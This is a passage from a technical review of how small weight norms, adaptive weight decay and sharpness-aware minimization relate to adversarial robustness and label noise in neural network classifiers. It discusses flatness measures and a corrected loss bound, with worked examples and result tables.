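The averaging classifier needs a much smaller norm than the one with separate units when the network uses ReLU, but the reverse is true for the new activation with p = 3. Min and Vidal proved that the averaging classifier fails against attacks slightly longer than 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters in the two classes, while the classifier with separate units withstands attacks up to about 0.71. For K = 100, 1/√K is 0.1. They conjecture that gradient flow finds the averaging classifier with ReLU and the one with separate units when p is at least 3, and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. On real data sets, shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks.

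The effect of a small norm on robustness therefore depends on which functions the architecture can represent with small weights, and those functions may be robust or fragile.

### How long the bias takes to act

Even when the minimum-norm solution is the most robust one, training may not get close to it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between the points. Gradient descent converges to it, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

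The boundary's position is a fraction. Its numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights, and its denominator is the difference between the two units' weights, which grows roughly like ln(ηt), where η is the learning rate. Halving the boundary's distance from the ideal position therefore requires squaring ηt. If the constant is 1, that distance is about 0.14 when ηt is 1,000 and 0.07 when it is 1,000,000.

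Adversarial training in linear classification has a similar limit. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes how gradient descent on logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks tends towards a robust max-margin direction, and improves on an earlier proof that required step sizes exponentially small in √d.

The slow convergence weakens both sides of the argument, because a practical training run may stop long before it reaches the robustness or fragility that a theorem predicts in the limit. Vardi and colleagues trained to a loss below 10⁻³⁰, with an increasing learning rate, to get close to the solutions their theorem describes.

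### Adaptive weight decay

Practical evidence linking small norms and robustness comes from Ghiasi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*. Ordinary weight decay uses a fixed coefficient. Their method resets the coefficient at every step to

λ = c‖∇L(w)‖/‖w‖

so that the pull on the weights is always the same fraction of the loss gradient. With c = 0.022, its length is 2.2% of the gradient's length.

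They combined fixed and adaptive weight decay with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, tuning the coefficient separately for each. The table compares the best networks. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the same limit, and each cell lists the result for fixed decay first, then the result for adaptive decay.

| Data | Weight norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
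| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 → 7.1 | 84.3 → 87.1 | 45.2 → 50.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 60.2 → 61.4 | 22.5 → 27.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.6 → 15.0 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 16.7 → 19.7 |
| SVHN | 102.1 → 5.4 | 92.0 → 93.0 | 44.2 → 47.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 14.4 → 9.1 | 84.0 → 85.4 | 78.7 → 79.2 |
| Flowers | 19.9 → 13.9 | 91.0 → 90.4 | 32.4 → 39.2 |

Adaptive decay gave a smaller norm and higher robust accuracy on all six data sets, but the size of one change does not predict the size of the other. On SVHN, the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 3 points, while on Flowers the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 7 points. The norm is also a poor guide to which of two different networks is more robust. With fixed decay on CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network had a norm of 22.7 and robust accuracy of 21.9%, while a wide residual network had more than twice the norm and slightly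 higher robust accuracy, 22.5%.

These networks contain batch normalisation, so the size of many of their weights has no effect on the outputs. The smaller norm may therefore be a by-product. Adaptive decay also reduces robust overfitting, the rise in loss on attacked test images late in training, which could account for the gain even if the norm has no effect. Ghiasi and colleagues say only that the small norms might contribute.

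Adaptive decay also helps more as the perturbation limit grows. When Ghiasi and colleagues trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10, it added 0.5 points at a limit of 2/255, 2.3 at 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255. SAM, by contrast, helps most against the smallest changes and gives almost no protection at 8/255 on that data set. All the networks in the adaptive decay experiments had adversarial training, so the results do not show that a small norm protects a network trained without it.

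Sharpness-aware training and adaptive weight decay can complement each other. On CIFAR-100 with adaptive decay, replacing SGD with ASAM, the variant of SAM that scales its shift to the size of each weight, raised robust accuracy from 27.2% to 29.5%. With a fixed decay coefficient of 0.0005, the switch made almost no difference (22.5% and 22.6%), though ASAM reached 26.4% with a larger fixed coefficient. If ASAM worked mainly by shrinking weights, we would expect it to help less when weight decay is already strong.

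### Wrong labels are a separate matter

The minimum-norm solution fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so it memorises label noise. A norm penalty can prevent this, because it allows the model to leave some labels unfitted when fitting them would require large weights.

Suppose three training inputs are at (1, 0) with the correct label 1, and a fourth, at (1, 0.1), has the wrong label −1. The only weight vector that fits all four labels exactly is (1, −20), with a norm of 20. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives (0.52, −1.38), with a norm of 1.5. Its output on the mislabelled input is 0.38, so it predicts the true class despite the wrong label.

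This example also shows how wrong labels can make a model vulnerable to adversarial inputs. If all four labels were right, the minimum-norm fit would be (1, 0), and an attacker would have to move the first input by 1 to change its class. After the model memorises the wrong label, a move of 0.05 is enough, because the output must fall from 1 to −1 between two inputs 0.1 apart.

Memorisation does not always require large weights. If the mislabelled input were (1, 10) instead, the exact fit would be (1, −0.2), with a norm of 1.02. The model could memorise the wrong label through the second coordinate and hardly change its predictions for other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues cite work on this effect, called benign overfitting, in which a minimum-norm model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new data well. Much less is known about nonlinear networks. Frei and colleagues noted in 2023 that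 all informative guarantees for such networks with label noise required fewer examples than input dimensions.

In classification, small weights also help by limiting the outputs, so that well-fitted clean examples keep contributing to the gradient. Neither this effect nor the difficulty of memorising wrong labels with small weights depends on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. A method could therefore resist wrong labels by keeping weights small and still be easy to fool with adversarial inputs.

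Ghiasi and colleagues also tested adaptive weight decay on wrong labels, this time without adversarial training. They compared two 34-layer networks that both reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, the one with adaptive decay was about 4 points more accurate. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about 2 points. They attribute the gains to the large gradients that mislabelled examples produce late in training, which automatically strengthen the decay. The penalty from SAM's shifted Jacobian is also strongest on badly fitted examples.

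A similar effect appeared on the original CIFAR-100 labels, some of which are wrong. A 50-layer network fitted 95.3% of the training images with adaptive decay and 98.6% with fixed decay, and test accuracy was 83.2% in both cases. Many of the images that the network with adaptive decay failed to fit had wrong labels, showed two objects or belonged to overlapping classes. The weight norm was 14.4 with adaptive decay and 17.9 with fixed decay, a much smaller difference than in most of the adversarial training runs.

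## Is flatness the cause of the robustness?

SAM was designed to find flat solutions, so flatness was the original explanation for its resistance to wrong labels and adversarial inputs. This explanation has problems because SAM's solutions are flat by some measures and sharp by others, and some very flat solutions predict badly.

### Does SAM find flatter solutions?

SAM usually finds flatter solutions, if flatness means that the largest curvature of the training loss is low. Foret and colleagues measured a drop in this curvature from about 24 to 1.0, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also reports lower values with SAM than with SGD in several image networks.

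However, this curvature depends on the scale of the weights as well as on what the network computes. Stutz and colleagues doubled the scale of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without changing its robustness, and the largest curvature fell from 1,990 to 505. Halving the scale raised it to 7,936. Low curvature may therefore reflect large weights, and SAM enlarges the weights of some networks.

Other measures avoid this problem, and some of them give the opposite answer. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. They repeated each comparison ten times, with the same starting weights and order of examples for every method, and measured sharpness in three ways:

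- SAM-sharpness is the average change in loss over 100 small weight shifts, divided by ρ.
- The Fisher–Rao norm combines the weights with the gradient of the loss.
- Relative flatness combines the last layer's weights with the curvature in that layer. Despite its name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

The last two don't change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to match. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with test accuracy in per cent.

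| Training | Test accuracy | SAM-sharpness | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 0.000014 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 0.000058 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 0.000034 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 0.000087 | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 0.19 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 0.13 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The plain network is the flattest by all three measures and the least accurate. SAM raises accuracy by 7.4 points, and accuracy on corrupted images from 58.6% to 66.3%, but it also increases sharpness by every measure. The study did not test adversarial inputs or SAM's resistance to wrong labels.

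The pattern has exceptions. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and made the solution slightly flatter by both measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues could compute. On CIFAR-10, a radius of only 0.0025 also gave a flatter and slightly more accurate network than plain training. In their test of different radii, the most accurate network used ρ = 0.25 and had a relative flatness of 4,876. Raising ρ to 0.5 increased the Fisher–Rao norm further, but accuracy fell to 62.9%.

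Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network learns. They support this with a small experiment on two rings of points, one inside the other. As they moved the rings closer together, the networks trained on them became sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly.

Confidence may explain much of the table more simply. The usual classification loss has almost no curvature on examples that a network fits very confidently. Adding the reported gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100% for the plain network and 97.7% for the one with augmentation and SAM. SAM also made the networks less overconfident on test images. The plain network may therefore look flat mainly because it fits its training labels so confidently. Mason-Williams and colleagues leave the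 cause open.

This still leaves a disagreement with Zhou and colleagues, who found that SAM reached flatter solutions. They used the standard training settings, which include augmentation, so the last two rows are the closest match to their comparison. In those rows, SAM lowers SAM-sharpness by about a third but raises the Fisher–Rao norm by 41% and relative flatness by 71%. The choice of measure could explain the disagreement.

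### Flat solutions that predict badly

Even if SAM always found the flattest solution, that solution might not be a good one. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a task where each input is a list of 1s and −1s and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by total curvature and used the version of SAM that reduces it, which trains on one example at a time. Whether the flattest solution was a good one depended on small details of the network.

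| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions predict well? | Does SAM's solution predict well? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

(One heading in the paper implies that SAM succeeds in the network with bias, but the introduction and the summary table both report that it fails.)

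A network with a bias can memorise the training set by giving each example its own hidden unit, which stays off for all other training inputs. Wen and colleagues proved that such a network can be as flat as any network that fits the training set exactly. With 30 binary input values and 100 training examples, the memorising network can be wrong on all but 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Another network is equally flat and right on every input, so flatness alone cannot distinguish the two.

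The network with layer normalisation is the most informative case because some of its flattest solutions predict badly, yet SAM finds one that predicts well. Something other than low sharpness must be guiding SAM there. In the network without a bias, flatness does guarantee good predictions, but the proof relies on the flattest solutions having small weights. Weight decay, which does not target sharpness, also led to a flat solution with perfect test accuracy in that network, so flatness and a small weight norm are hard to separate.

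### Relative sharpness and confidence

For adversarial inputs, the most direct attempt to derive robustness from flatness concerns the last layer. Let φ be the vector of features that enters it, w its weights and pⱼ the probability the network gives to class j. Walter and colleagues use a simplified version of relative flatness, which they call relative sharpness:

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

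For one example, the product of the last two factors is the total curvature of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights. Multiplying by ‖w‖² corrects for the scale of those weights. The sum Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.5 for two equally likely classes and about 0.02 when one class has 99% probability.

SAM tends to shrink the last layer's weights and activations, which are the first two factors. This does not guarantee a lower κ, because smaller weights and activations also make the network less confident, which raises the third factor. Suppose a network has two classes, one feature with value 1, and last-layer weights of 1 and −1. The table shows the effect of multiplying both weights by the same number.

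| Multiplier | Difference between logits | Probability of predicted class | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 |

The weights in the middle row are half those in the last row, and relative sharpness is 37 times as high. SAM can therefore make a confident network sharper by shrinking the weights of its last layer, which may be part of what Mason-Williams and colleagues measured.

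The table also shows why low relative sharpness doesn't necessarily mean robustness. The predictions in the three rows differ only in confidence. They all change when the feature drops below zero, so an attacker has to change the feature by the same amount in each row.

### Local protection and confident errors

Walter and colleagues argue that flatness limits how fast the loss can rise near an input. Their derivation has three steps:

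1. An input change of length δ changes the features by at most Lδ, where L is the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch an input change.
2. The last layer multiplies features by weights, so a change in the features has the same effect on the output as some change in w. If the features have length at least r, the relative size of that weight change is at most Lδ/r.
3. A Taylor expansion of the loss gives a term proportional to the gradient, a term proportional to κ and a remainder. At a minimum, they set the gradient term to zero.

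For k classes and m features, the resulting limit on the rise in loss is

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

A lower κ reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The distance within which the loss is guaranteed to stay low is therefore limited even when κ is zero. This is what Walter and colleagues mean when they conclude that flatness gives local but not global protection. They don't intend the formula as a practical guarantee, because it is far from tight.

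To test the idea, they multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracked the loss during a weak 25-step attack. Larger factors made the networks flatter and reduced the rise in loss. With a factor of 50, the loss on an example image stayed almost constant for part of the attack and then rose sharply.

This experiment supports the claim about loss but provides little evidence about misclassification, because the original and rescaled networks misclassify the same images at the same points along the attack. The flat region around an image can widen without moving the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that the protected region is too small to prevent label changes. They varied sharpness only by rescaling, so the experiment does not test what SAM does to a network.

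Their other main finding is that under stronger attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, relative sharpness rises to a peak and then falls almost to zero as the attack proceeds, while the loss keeps growing. The adversarial input ends up in a flat region, which they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the network is confident and wrong.

The formula for κ explains this pattern because it does not contain the correct label. With two classes, a network that gives the right class a probability of 99% has the same confidence factor as one that gives the wrong class 99%. An attack that moves the network from the first case to the second crosses the decision boundary, where the two probabilities are equal and the factor is at its highest. Low sharpness at an input therefore indicates confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct.

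### A missing term in the guarantee

The third step of the derivation contains an error. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that at a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero but the gradients of individual examples usually are not. A guarantee for one image needs that image's own gradient to be zero, but with the usual classification loss, this gradient is never zero at finite weights unless all the features are zero.

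Opazo's counterexample has a single feature, equal to the input. All three training inputs are 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The training loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of ⅔, for instance with weights of 0 for class 0 and log 2 (0.693) for class 1. The gradients of the three examples then cancel. If the input moves from 1 to 0.99, the loss for label 1 rises by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the guarantee's formula allows.

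The missing gradient term accounts for almost all of the rise. The loss changes at a rate of ⅓ × 0.693 = 0.231, or by 0.00231 over a distance of 0.01. The example is also a tiny case of label noise, since its inputs are identical but their labels conflict. Such data prevent the individual gradients from vanishing.

The error also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and changed the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For a change of 0.1% of the features' length, the gradient term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. For changes of up to 0.3%, the actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term in every case. The two terms were about equal at 1%, so omitting the gradient term is most serious for very small changes, where flatness was supposed to protect best.

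Another defect of relative sharpness is that it changes when the same vector is added to the last-layer weights of every class, even though this shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example with weights 1 and −1, adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, which raises ‖w‖² from 2 to 202 and makes relative sharpness 101 times as large. The error was small in the five ResNets, where this effect inflated the measure by 10 to 12% at first and weight decay then brought the excess down towards zero.

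Opazo's repaired bound avoids both problems. If the features change by a vector d, the loss rises by at most

‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

where g is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the last-layer weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample, the repaired bound is 0.00232, almost exactly the true rise. Solving for the distance at which the bound reaches a chosen tolerance τ gives a safe radius in feature space:

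2τ/(‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²τ/2))

For τ = 0.0001, the safe radius in the counterexample is 0.00043. The original formula gives 0.030, about 70 times as far.

The repaired bound covers changes to the features. Applying it to images requires dividing the radius by L, which needs a separate proof of how much the earlier layers can stretch an input change. Opazo does not provide such a proof for the trained networks or measure their robustness to altered images.

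Part of the original claim still holds. An example with a small gradient is protected against small changes, and a confident, correct prediction usually has a small gradient. But the repaired bound contains the gradient and the differences between the last-layer weights, and no longer contains the curvature at the current weights, so a flat solution does not by itself improve the bound. The observation that adversarial inputs end up in flat regions of confident error also still holds, because it does not depend on the missing term.

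### Flatness of the adversarial loss

The strongest evidence for a link between flatness and robustness comes from adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues measured how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights move, recomputing the attack after each weight shift. For their average-case measure, they used random shifts of up to 50% of each layer's weight norm. For their worst-case measure, they searched for the most damaging shift of up to 0.075%. Because both limits are relative to the weights, rescaling a layer does not change the result.

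They compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Average-case flatness correlated strongly (coefficient 0.85) with low loss on attacked test images. The table shows some of the networks at the end of training. The first column of figures gives the percentage error rate under AutoAttack. In the other two, lower values mean flatter solutions.

| Training | Error under attack | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
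|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With the SiLU activation function | 60.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With AutoAugment | 54.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Sharpness also rose during training as robust overfitting began, and networks whose training was stopped early were both flatter and more robust. Flatness and robustness are therefore linked within single training runs as well as between methods.

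The link between flatness and robustness is looser than the correlation may suggest. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, had the lowest average-case sharpness of the 19 methods in the full comparison, but nine others had lower error under attack. SiLU lowered this error slightly but raised average-case sharpness. For worst-case sharpness, which is closer to what SAM targets, the correlation was only 0.54.

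A correlation between flatness and robustness also doesn't show that flatness causes robustness, since strong regularisation could reduce overfitting and sharpness separately. Adversarial weight perturbation is better evidence of a causal link because it deliberately flattens the adversarial loss, and this improves robustness unless the weight shifts are too large.

None of this carries over directly to SAM without adversarial training. SAM flattens the loss on unaltered images, and Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness of that loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness. Flatness of the adversarial loss can be informative about robustness because that loss is computed on attacked images.

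### Wrong labels and the timing of the benefit

The main objection to the flatness explanation under label noise is that test accuracy peaks long before the training loss converges. Baek and colleagues therefore argue that the sharpness of the final solution cannot explain SAM's higher peak test accuracy. They add that even when a problem has only one minimum, the best accuracy reached during training can depend on the path taken to that minimum.

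In the linear experiment, full-batch SAM with a large radius reached a flatter solution but had lower test accuracy. A rough calculation shows how a flat solution can be a bad one. The inputs have a squared length of about 5, so an example with margin z contributes 5σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) to the total curvature. Near the point where clean and noisy gradients balance, the margins are about 0.4 and −0.4, and each example contributes about 1.2. If the model later memorises every label, including the wrong ones, with a margin of 5, each example contributes only 0.033, which makes the solution 36 times flatter.

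Some evidence from deep networks supports the opposite view, that memorisation leads to sharper solutions. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels until it fitted all the labels, reaching nearly the same training loss each time. Relative flatness, for which higher values mean sharper solutions, rose from 33.7 with the original labels to 38.6 with 20% random labels and 47.1 with all labels random. The Fisher–Rao norm rose far more, from 0.03 to 108 and 283. However, they computed this norm with the original labels rather than the labels used in training, so much of its rise may reflect predictions that don't match the original labels.

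The increase in relative flatness is small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. The network that had memorised only random labels scored 47.1, while the one trained with augmentation and SAM scored 4,971 and reached 90.8% test accuracy. Sharpness may help to compare networks that differ only in their training labels, but it does not reliably show which of two differently trained networks has memorised more.

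On clean data, flatness matches the timing of SAM's benefit much better. Zhou and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 175 epochs, then switched to SAM for the last 25. The test error was nearly the same as when SAM was used throughout. In further runs, one to five epochs of SAM at the end were enough. The largest curvature dropped just as quickly after the switch. Using SAM only early in training had little effect on accuracy or sharpness.

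In their explanation, SAM first leaves the fairly sharp minimum that SGD has found, then settles at a flatter one in the same valley, much as in the example with two weights. Their proofs cover squared loss and SAM without rescaling, so they apply only loosely to the networks in the experiments.

The late benefit on clean data therefore probably has a different cause from the early benefit under label noise. A few late epochs of SAM might still improve final accuracy under label noise by undoing some memorisation. Flatness remains a plausible cause of the late benefit on clean data, since the two appear at the same time. But switching to SAM also changes the size of the weights and activations, and Zhou and colleagues' switching experiments do not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of lower curvature.
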